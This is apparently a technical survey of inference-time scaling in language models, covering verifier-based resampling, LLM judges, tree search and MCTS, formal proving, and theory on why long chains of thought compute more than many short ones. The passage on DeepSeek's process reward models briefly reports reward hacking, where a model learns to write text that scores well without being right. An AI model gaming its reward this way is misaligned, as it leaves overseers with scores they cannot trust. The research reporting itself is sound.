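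*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) measured the cap on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger hidden test suites decided whether a program was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

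Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. As a result, many weak models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The coverage curves show no limit this strict, since every model's coverage would eventually rise with more samples.

More sampling can even do harm if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, a wrong program that passed the tests as −4, and no passing program as 0. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this experiment. Easy tasks produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The best limit depends heavily on the penalty and the model. Without a penalty, extra samples stop helping but do no harm.

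Iyengar's results are compatible with the finding about weak models because the two papers measure different things. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If tests with these rates also accepted every correct program, about 12% of the accepted programs from a weak model that is right 10% of the time would be wrong, compared with 3% from a strong model that is right 90% of the time. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

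Asking more judges may not help either. Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight language models on 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, so a majority verdict tended to repeat the mistake, and making nine calls to a judge instead of one barely changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the model drew 64 samples.

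### Proof checkers and unit tests

A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so f is zero, the cap is 100%, and every covered problem counts as solved. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses plain repeated sampling, writing complete proofs from scratch and checking each with Lean. On PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, it solved 59 problems with 64 attempts per problem and 93 with 2,048. The second result was the best among open-source systems on the leaderboard, but it took 32 times as many samples to solve 1.6 times as many problems.

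Even when proofs can be checked exactly, a smaller model can need more computation than a larger one to reach the same score. On miniF2F, an easier collection, the 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover needed 2,048 attempts to reach 89.8%, while the 32-billion version needed only 32. If their proofs are about equally long, the smaller model used around eight times as much computation. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) reports a similar result for another family of provers on part of PutnamBench, where a 32-billion-parameter model solved 40% of the problems with less computation than an 8-billion-parameter model needed to solve 20%.

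That same 8-billion-parameter model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, did far worse on *MathlibLemma* (2026), a benchmark of small facts that mathematicians take for granted but that Lean's library lacks. It proved 13 of 4,028 statements, with 16 attempts at each. Lean can check each attempt immediately, so the low score came from how rarely the model wrote a correct proof.

Unit tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed, in some cases because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

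Rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because another correct sample may be accepted, but it still hurts results when there are few samples. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored each patch for correctness. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. A lenient threshold was worth using with at least two attempts per issue, and a stricter one with at least four.

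### Verification for recent reasoning models

Most of the coverage curves above come from models of 2024 or earlier, which wrote short chains. Hariri and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer reasoning models on 186 problems from mathematics competitions of 2025 and 2026. They drew 80 samples per problem and had one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rate each solution without seeing the reference answer:

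| Model | Coverage with 80 samples | Accuracy of the top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |

The gaps run from 8 to 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for the old Llama model on MATH. The problems, the verifier and the number of samples all differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the change comes from better selection. Selection also has much less room to help when a model is right most of the time.

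Sampling more answers can still reduce accuracy if the score used to choose among them is poor, because each extra sample is another chance to find a wrong answer with a high score. On an earlier set of 120 competition problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 was right 75.6% of the time with one sample, and voting over 80 samples raised this to 78.3%. But accuracy fell to 65.8% when Hariri and colleagues chose the chain whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a common measure of a model's confidence.

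When a verifier beats a vote, it may be judging the candidates well, or it may just be solving the problem better than the model that wrote them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two in tests on questions about videos. The weakest of five verifiers gained the most from seeing the candidates, and weak verifiers sometimes followed an answer's position in the list instead of the video. The verifier's own problem-solving could also inflate the scores of gpt-oss-20b at low effort in the table, since Qwen3.6 could probably have solved many of those problems unaided.

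The results in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation less well. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among attempts by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in one attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1%. Gemini's choices scored 86.5%, a little over a third of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among one attempt each by three different models achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

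Kwok and colleagues' verifier compares two attempts at a time. A standard judge gives each attempt a single score, which led to ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Their verifier instead averages 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which removes the ties. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the early evaluations. As with Iyengar's judges, repeating the evaluation averages out random errors but not errors that all the evaluations share.

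Comparing answers to choose the best one takes additional compute. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes two kinds of tournament for choosing among proofs written in ordinary language. A knockout among 64 proofs takes 63 comparisons. Comparing every pair is more accurate but takes 2,016. Kwok and colleagues avoid most of those comparisons by running a first round and then comparing every attempt only with the few leaders.

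A compromise that takes less compute is to let every sample vote, weighted by its verifier score. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), this beat both plain voting and best-of-n on AIME 2024 with eight or more samples from a small model that writes short chains of thought. The trend also held for a model that writes long ones. Weighted voting still plateaus, as Brown and colleagues found when they used it.

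No selector is best on every task. Iyengar tested one that combines many verifiers into a single score and submits the highest-scoring answer. It reached 86–93% on the MATH problems, where a system using individual judges reached about 81%. On GPQA it scored about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge. Iyengar proposes measuring the model and verifier on a small set of problems with known answers, then using the success formula to decide how to divide the budget between sampling and checking. In most of the settings tested, this came within one percentage point of the best division found in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

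## Tree search guided by a scoring model

Best-of-n scores only finished chains, so the model completes a chain even if it goes wrong in the second line. Tree search scores partial solutions and stops extending the weak ones. How much compute this saves depends on how well a partial solution's score predicts whether it will lead to a correct answer.

### Proposing and scoring steps

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, divides such a system into four parts:

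- a proposal mechanism, which generates candidate next steps
- an evaluation mechanism, which estimates how promising each partial solution is
- a goal test, which recognises a finished solution
- a search strategy, which chooses the line to extend next

The language model does the proposing and often the evaluating as well, while the outside program runs the search.

The designer decides what counts as a step, which can be a sentence, an equation or a move in a puzzle. Short steps let the program drop a bad idea early, but they make the tree deeper and require more calls to the scorer. At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues describe systems in which every node of the tree is a complete solution, and extending a node means rewriting that solution.

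The program can't consider every possible next step, so it samples a few separately or prompts the model to list, say, five options at once. A list often contains less variety than separate samples, according to Sharon, because models tuned as assistants tend to favour a few likely ideas. If the model never proposes the step that a solution needs, even a perfect scorer can't select it.

Scoring also takes computation. Wei and colleagues estimate the computation needed to run a model as twice its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes, and add this up for the generator and the scorer. A scorer as large as the generator can therefore double the total if it processes as many tokens, and this increase would not be counted in a comparison based only on generated tokens. Across the studies in their survey, using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation worked well.

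### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

The best-known early test used the Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so 10 − 4 leaves 6, 9 and 13, and every puzzle takes three steps.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, prompted GPT-4 to propose possible operations at each step. A second prompt then asked whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the possible ratings. The program collected three ratings for each candidate, kept the best five candidates and repeated the process. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, the results were:

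| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first operation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. These chains continued anyway, whereas the tree search could reject the operation immediately.

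The tree search needed far more computation than a single chain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it used about 70 nodes per puzzle with four model calls each, or about 280 calls in total. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because later steps depend only on the numbers that remain and no line of search is longer than three steps. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) counts nearly 13,000 distinct expressions for any four numbers, few enough for an ordinary program to check them all.

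These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short chains of thought and rarely revised them. Current reasoning models can try and reject combinations within a single chain, so the 4% is a poor guide to their performance.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts rates a candidate before exploring what follows from it, and doesn't revise the rating afterwards. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps updating its estimates as the tree grows. It makes many passes, usually called simulations, and each pass has four stages:

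1. **Select.** The program starts at the question and follows the existing tree, choosing one step at each fork, until it reaches a partial solution that it hasn't yet extended.
2. **Expand.** The model proposes several next steps, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** A value model scores the new partial solutions. Early game-playing programs instead played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won, which explains the "Monte Carlo" in the name.
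4. **Back up.** The program carries the score back along the path to the question. Every step on the path gets one more visit and a new average value.

When the passes run out, the program commits to a next step, typically one with many visits, and starts a new search from there.

The selection stage has to divide the passes between steps that have done well and steps that have had little testing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does this with a rule called PUCT. From state s, it chooses the step a with the highest value of

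$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Q(s,a) is the average value of the passes that have gone through step a. P(s,a), the prior, is the probability the model gave the step before any search. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the step, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all the options at that fork. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search visits the step and grows slowly as it visits the other options.

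Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 16 passes through a fork with three options:

| Step | Visits | Average value | Prior | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The next pass goes to A. If A's average stays at 0.50, the three passes after that also go to A. By then A's bonus has fallen and B's has risen enough for the fifth pass to go to B.

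An older rule, UCT, has no prior. Its bonus is c × √(ln(parent's visits) ÷ (step's visits)), where c is a constant. The bonus is infinite for a step with no visits, so the program has to try every step once. PUCT can leave a step with a low prior untried, which saves computation if the prior is good, but the search may miss the right step if the prior is poor.

### Why it worked in Go and chess

AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). During training, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network learned from those moves and from the results of the games, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

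Board games suit this loop. The rules fix the list of legal moves, usually a few dozen in chess and at most 361 points on a Go board. The program can compute exactly which position each move leads to. The rules also decide the result of every game, so self-play can supply the value model with as many correctly labelled positions as computing time allows.

*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same design learned all three games, but that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A value model for a general-purpose language model would have to judge many kinds of unfinished work, including algebra and programs.

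### DeepSeek's failed attempts

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to build a similar loop for language (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its researchers prompted the language model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags, then used MCTS guided by a pre-trained value model to find answers to a collection of questions. They trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so the researchers limited how many times the program could extend each node. This could trap the search in a local optimum, a line that scores better than its neighbours although a better one exists elsewhere. If the limit is four continuations and none contains the necessary idea, searching further below them doesn't help.

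The other obstacle was the value model. It guided every step of the search, so its mistakes affected everything the search produced. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged small steps accurately, and couldn't get it to keep improving over repeated rounds of training, as AlphaZero's did.

The account has no scores or search budgets for these attempts, so it's hard to know how close they came to succeeding. DeepSeek also cautions that its failures don't show the approach can't work. It found that MCTS with a pre-trained value model could improve answers at test time, but it couldn't get the model to improve itself repeatedly through search.

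DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Suppose a solution to the farmyard puzzle has three steps: ten hens have 20 legs, 28 − 20 = 8, so there are eight rabbits. An outcome reward model can mark the whole solution as wrong. A process reward model can give the first two steps high scores and the third a low one, so a search can return to the second step and try another continuation.

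In principle, a process reward model scores whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates whether the solution will succeed. The difference often disappears in practice because human labels for each step are expensive. Researchers can instead label a step automatically by running several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer, which gives a low score to a step that is correct but useless.

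DeepSeek gives several reasons for dropping process reward models from its training. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale. Another problem was reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to write text that scores well without being right. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek still considered these models good at ranking finished answers and helpful in guided search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. For reasoning problems, it used automatic checks of the final answer instead.

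*DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that MCTS could complement R1's long chains, but the evidence it gives there is for majority voting, a simpler method that raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

A bad scorer can also mislead a search at test time, as it can mislead best-of-n. Wei and colleagues report that more search can lower accuracy when the scorer is only weakly related to correctness. They find that tree search helps most when the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, where gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding are common. The gains are usually marginal for open-ended writing. The benefit also depends on problem difficulty, as Snell and colleagues found for beam search in 2024.

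### When a larger search gave worse answers

A decline can have causes other than a poor scorer. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model and value model fixed and changed how the search chose among steps. They used Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on each task's training set, and treated each line of text as a step. The value model was a copy of the network with an extra output for the score. They trained it on 51 sampled solutions per training problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

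They compared an AlphaZero-style search using PUCT with their own method, ReSCALE, and gave both more passes and larger trees at each budget level:

| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

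Best-of-32, with the same value model choosing the answer, scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24. The large AlphaZero-style search did no better on GSM8K, even though it used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem and best-of-32 used 3,500.

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led to wrong answers and found that the program kept revisiting a few steps and neglected the others. Larger budgets made the imbalance worse. The AlphaZero-style search also favours the most visited step when choosing which to take, so a step visited often early could be chosen over a better one that had been neglected.

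ReSCALE changes how the search chooses at the root, where the program must commit to its next step. It first adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate's log probability and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling candidates without replacement, with more probable ones more likely to be drawn.

Sequential Halving then divides the passes among the candidates. With eight candidates and 24 passes, there are three rounds of eight passes. Each candidate gets one pass in the first round, so all of them are tested before any gets a larger share of the budget. The program then drops the worse half. The remaining four get two passes each, and the last two get four each.

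In a separate run on GSM8K with 50 passes, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

The method still depends heavily on the value model. To rank the candidates, the program multiplies each one's estimated value by at least 50, then adds the candidate's log probability and noise. Without the noise, a candidate whose estimated value is 0.1 higher would therefore rank above one that is 100 times as probable.

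The decline on GSM8K is fairly convincing because it is about three times the typical variation between search settings, but on the Game of 24 it is only slightly larger than that variation. A small AlphaZero-style search scored highest on that task, at 86.7%, compared with 85.9% for the best ReSCALE setting. Results from small searches varied widely there, so the top score may be partly luck. On GSM8K, ReSCALE gained 3.3 points between the small and large budgets but used at least eight times as many tokens.

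The results show that, with the same models, a poor selection rule can waste a larger budget. But they can't show whether tree search would help a model that already checks its work and backtracks within a chain, because Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, wrote short solutions without revising them. Such a model may have little to gain on problems this easy, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of the harder MATH500 problems with one chain each. The value model also had the advantage of training on the same kind of problem as the test, whereas DeepSeek needed one that worked for reasoning more broadly.

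### Formal proof

Formal proof is more like a board game. A prover working in Lean can write a proof as a series of commands. Lean either rejects a command or applies it and returns what remains to be proved. The program therefore has an exact record of its state and can discard invalid steps at once. When nothing remains, the proof is complete, so the value model can learn from results that are certain.

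Unlike a board game, proof search has no short list of legal moves, because a command can cite any theorem in the library or introduce a new formula. One command can also split the problem into several parts, all of which the search has to prove. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step. Since a valid command may lead nowhere, the program still needs to estimate which partial proofs are promising.

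*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a prover modelled on AlphaZero. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Unlike a game program, which can generate endless positions through self-play, a prover needs a supply of statements to prove. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements translated automatically into formal language.

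At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reports a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

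AlphaProof shows that an AlphaZero-style system can work when Lean checks every step, but it doesn't show how much of its success came from tree search. Pythagoras-Prover reached its results on university competition problems without a tree, by sampling whole proofs independently. A year after AlphaProof's result, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and had no tools, so it couldn't use Lean. In the announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. His description doesn't rule out several chains running in parallel, but the result shows that step-by-step formal checking wasn't necessary at this level.

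### Search as a source of training data

A search that is too slow for everyday questions may still be worth running during training, because the model can later use what it learned without repeating the search. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds MCTS into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. Its tree search has no trained value model, so it avoids one of DeepSeek's main difficulties.

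DeepSearch searches only on problems that the model usually fails. It extends lines of reasoning until they reach an answer or a length limit, then scores correct answers 1 and all other endings −1. If it finds no correct answer, it selects the wrong line in which the model was most confident, so that training can discourage that mistake. It then passes the score back along the line, giving more weight to later steps, and trains the model on these step-by-step scores. The trained model answers with an ordinary chain of reasoning, whereas other projects train models to write out a search, including its dead ends.

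Wu and colleagues also changed how the search chooses which partial solution to extend. Standard MCTS starts every pass at the question and works down the tree. DeepSearch instead compares all unextended partial solutions across the tree and continues from the most promising one. On very hard problems, this raised the average score of the selected lines from −0.82 to −0.65. Scores can only be 1 or −1, so the share of correct lines must have risen from 9% to 17.5%. Searching one problem still took about 18 minutes on average.

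They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 61.70% on six mathematical benchmarks:

| Further training | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| 325 ordinary steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| 1,875 ordinary steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| 50 steps with DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95% |

The gain over the starting model is 1.25 percentage points. Training that model had already taken about 24,000 GPU hours, so the method adds to a long training run rather than replacing it.

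Simply adding MCTS to the training gave a score of 60.27%, below the starting model's. Accuracy rose above the starting point only after Wu and colleagues changed how the program scored individual steps. Further adjustments brought it to 62.32%, and the new rule for choosing where to search added the last 0.63 points. The team compared these versions on the same six benchmarks used for the final score, so part of the gain may come from choosing a design that happened to suit those tests.

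## What one long chain can compute that many short ones cannot

Sampling and tree search both use extra computation to explore alternatives. This helps little when a problem requires one long calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before. Suppose that a ball is under one of five cups and that a problem lists a thousand shuffles of the cups. Chains that stop after the first hundred shuffles can't show where the ball ends up, no matter how many of their answers are combined by majority vote.

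Adding a thousand numbers is easier than combining a thousand shuffles, because a circuit can add the numbers in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Shuffles have no known shortcut like this. A team could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This would take ten rounds for a thousand shuffles, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but longer lists would need more rounds. Independent chains can't divide the work this way, because each round needs the results of the previous one and the chains can't share results.

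Here, a problem is serial if the number of rounds it needs keeps growing with the size of the input, even with many processors working at once. Some papers use a stricter definition. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem "inherently serial" only if it needs more rounds than any power of the logarithm of the input's length. By that definition, the cup problem is parallel, while accurately simulating many colliding particles is serial.

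### The depth of a forward pass

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes every token of its input at once. The layers run in sequence, and at each position a layer can use the previous layer's results from earlier positions. A longer prompt increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and can take any number of inputs. MAJORITY gates make it possible to count, so adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that tracking five cups through a series of shuffles is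 outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain adds to this for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not finding routes through a network of one-way streets |
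| About n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The limits in the first two rows again assume that certain classes of problems differ, which is widely believed but unproved. The last two rows describe what a slightly idealised transformer can do with the right weights, which training may not find.

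*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. To compute the next gate, the model looks up the gate's two inputs, which may be anywhere in the text so far. Each value it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can build on that value using all its layers again.

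Their argument also explains why a very short chain adds so little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible chains of 20 tokens, and a wide circuit can examine them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible chains of a thousand tokens, which is too many for any feasible circuit to examine. The number of possible chains stays manageable only if their length grows no faster than log n.

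Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on several serial problems. When tracking shuffles of five objects, models without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing, while models with a chain solved the task. Because a chain also provides more information during training, some of the models without one received the same intermediate results as training labels, but they still did worse than the models with a chain. On another problem, repeatedly squaring a number, a model with a chain needed only one layer.

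### Erasing the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on what they write. They trained small transformers to combine long lists of shuffles, using 60 of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. Models that wrote down the combined result after every shuffle were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

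Models trained to answer without a chain could follow only the beginning of a long list of shuffles. They tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Filler tokens don't extend this range. They give the model more positions to work with in each round, but because their content is fixed in advance, they don't carry a result from one pass to the next.

In theory, a four-layer model can combine several shuffles in one pass. But when He and colleagues trained models to skip some of the intermediate results, the models' accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

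The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, when the researchers described the shuffles in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the chain, it was right at most 3% of the time.

He et al. also erased the chains of four open reasoning models on mathematical problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. These losses show that the models rely on their chains, but not that the problems require serial computation, because a finished chain usually contains the answer and erasing the chain removes it. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B was right 33% of the time on AIME 2024, and the answer had already appeared in 38% of the half-chains.

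### A task with two possible destinations

Unlike these experiments, *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with many short ones. It uses a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The model receives the edges in random order, a starting vertex s and two possible destinations, t₁ and t₂. Exactly one destination is connected to s, and the model has to decide which. A random guess is right half the time.

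The usual version of the problem asks whether s is connected to a single destination. A path can prove a yes answer but not a no answer. With two destinations, every question has a path that proves its answer, so a program can check a chain by checking the path.

There is good reason to think that graph connectivity is serial. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) notes that, in a common type of parallel computing, all known methods for determining connectivity in graphs with few edges seem to need a number of rounds that grows with log n, even though the machines can exchange messages between rounds.

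The first theorem of Mirtaheri and colleagues compares two ways to use a transformer on a graph with n vertices. A single chain whose length can grow as a power of n can solve every problem of this kind, because it is long enough to search outward from s until it reaches a destination. The alternative is a majority vote among chains of fixed length. Even if the number of chains grows as any power of n, for infinitely many values of n there is a graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n.

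The second half of the theorem assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory (enough to store a few positions in the input). This is another common belief without a proof. The argument has four steps:

1. A TC⁰ circuit can closely imitate one forward pass, including the random choice of a token.
2. A chain of fixed length needs a fixed number of these circuits in a row, so the whole chain still fits in TC⁰.
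3. More chains make the circuit wider but not deeper, and the vote adds only one MAJORITY gate. The voting system therefore fits in TC⁰ too.
4. If the vote always beat guessing by at least 1/n, a TC⁰ circuit could solve the usual one-destination problem. That problem is as hard as any in L, so TC⁰ would contain all of L, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step tests whether s and t are connected by making two copies of the graph and using the circuit to determine whether s in the first copy leads to t in the first copy or to t in the second. If s and t are connected, the circuit always gives the right answer. If they aren't, the circuit can't distinguish the two destinations and is right only by chance, so repeating the test with new random labels soon produces a wrong answer.

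### Two paths

The first theorem covers only chains that stay the same length as the graph grows. To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler process, the vertex query model, which can get information about the graph only by querying a vertex and receiving a list of its neighbours. They assume that the number of queries a model can make is at most proportional to the length of its chain.

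Their second theorem concerns a graph made of two separate paths, each with L vertices and random labels. The start is at one end of a path, and the two destinations are the other end of that path and an end of the other path. Following the path from the start always identifies the destination connected to it, and takes at most L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half. For paths of 20 vertices, 19 queries are enough to guarantee the right answer, but nine give no improvement over guessing.

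With so few queries, there must be a place where the process has queried neither path. Even given the rest of the graph, the two left-hand pieces are equally likely to join the two right-hand pieces straight across or crosswise. Each chain therefore does no better than guessing, so voting across chains has no advantage to amplify.

### Bridge graphs

A search with nine queries fails on a 20-vertex path because it can't reach the end. The third theorem deals with searches that have enough queries to reach the destination if they are lucky. It uses bridge graphs, in which a row of junctions leads from the start, s, to the end. Two paths join each junction to the next, one with l edges and the other with 2l, so the shortest route through d such sections has ld edges. The search may query only s and vertices it has already discovered.

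At a junction, the search can't distinguish the two paths until it has followed one of them for l vertices. At best, it needs l queries for a section half the time and 2l the other half, or 1.5l on average. It may use fewer queries in a few sections, but the chance that its average over the whole graph is well below 1.5l shrinks exponentially with d. A simple search that tries the paths in random order needs 2l queries per section on average, because it sometimes follows an unused path back to the previous junction.

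For any δ between 0 and 1, the theorem gives these bounds:

| Number of queries | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| At most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld | At most 1/2 + exp(−0.75δ²d) |
| (1 + δ) × 2ld | At least 1 − exp(−0.5δ²d), with a suitable search |

With δ = 0.2 and 100 sections whose short paths have ten edges each, the shortest route has 1,000 edges. With 1,200 queries, 20% more than the shortest route needs, no search is right more than 55% of the time. With 2,400 queries, a suitable search is right at least 86% of the time. If the answer is chosen by a vote among shorter searches, the number of searches needed to reach two-thirds accuracy grows exponentially with the number of sections.

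### Short and long chains in practice

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with short paths of three edges, long paths of five and a dead end of three at each junction. They call a graph with d sections Bridge(d). Separate models learned from three kinds of chain, with the same total number of training tokens:

- **Shortest-Path** chains list only the vertices on the shortest route.
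- **Path** chains list a route that may include long paths but no dead ends.
- **DFS** chains list every vertex visited in a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another.

A program counted a chain as correct if it started at s, reached a destination and moved only to neighbours of vertices already in the chain. On Bridge(5), the DFS model produced a correct chain every time, the Path model 11.16% of the time and the Shortest-Path model never.

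The Shortest-Path model behaved as if it chose at random at each junction. In a 2025 conference talk, Mirtaheri and colleagues explained the odds. The first junction offers three ways on: the short path, the long path and the dead end. Later junctions offer a fourth, which is the other path back to the previous junction. The chance of choosing the short path every time is therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{3}\times\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{d-1} = \frac{1}{3\cdot 4^{d-1}}.$$

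The Path model can also take the long path, so its predicted chance is 2/3 at the first junction and 1/2 at each later one. Since a program can recognise a correct path, one success among many samples is enough. Keeping the chance of total failure, (1 − p)ᴺ, below 5% takes the following numbers of samples:

| Sections | Shortest-Path: chance per sample | Samples needed | Path: chance per sample | Samples needed |
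|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 35 | 1/3 | 8 |
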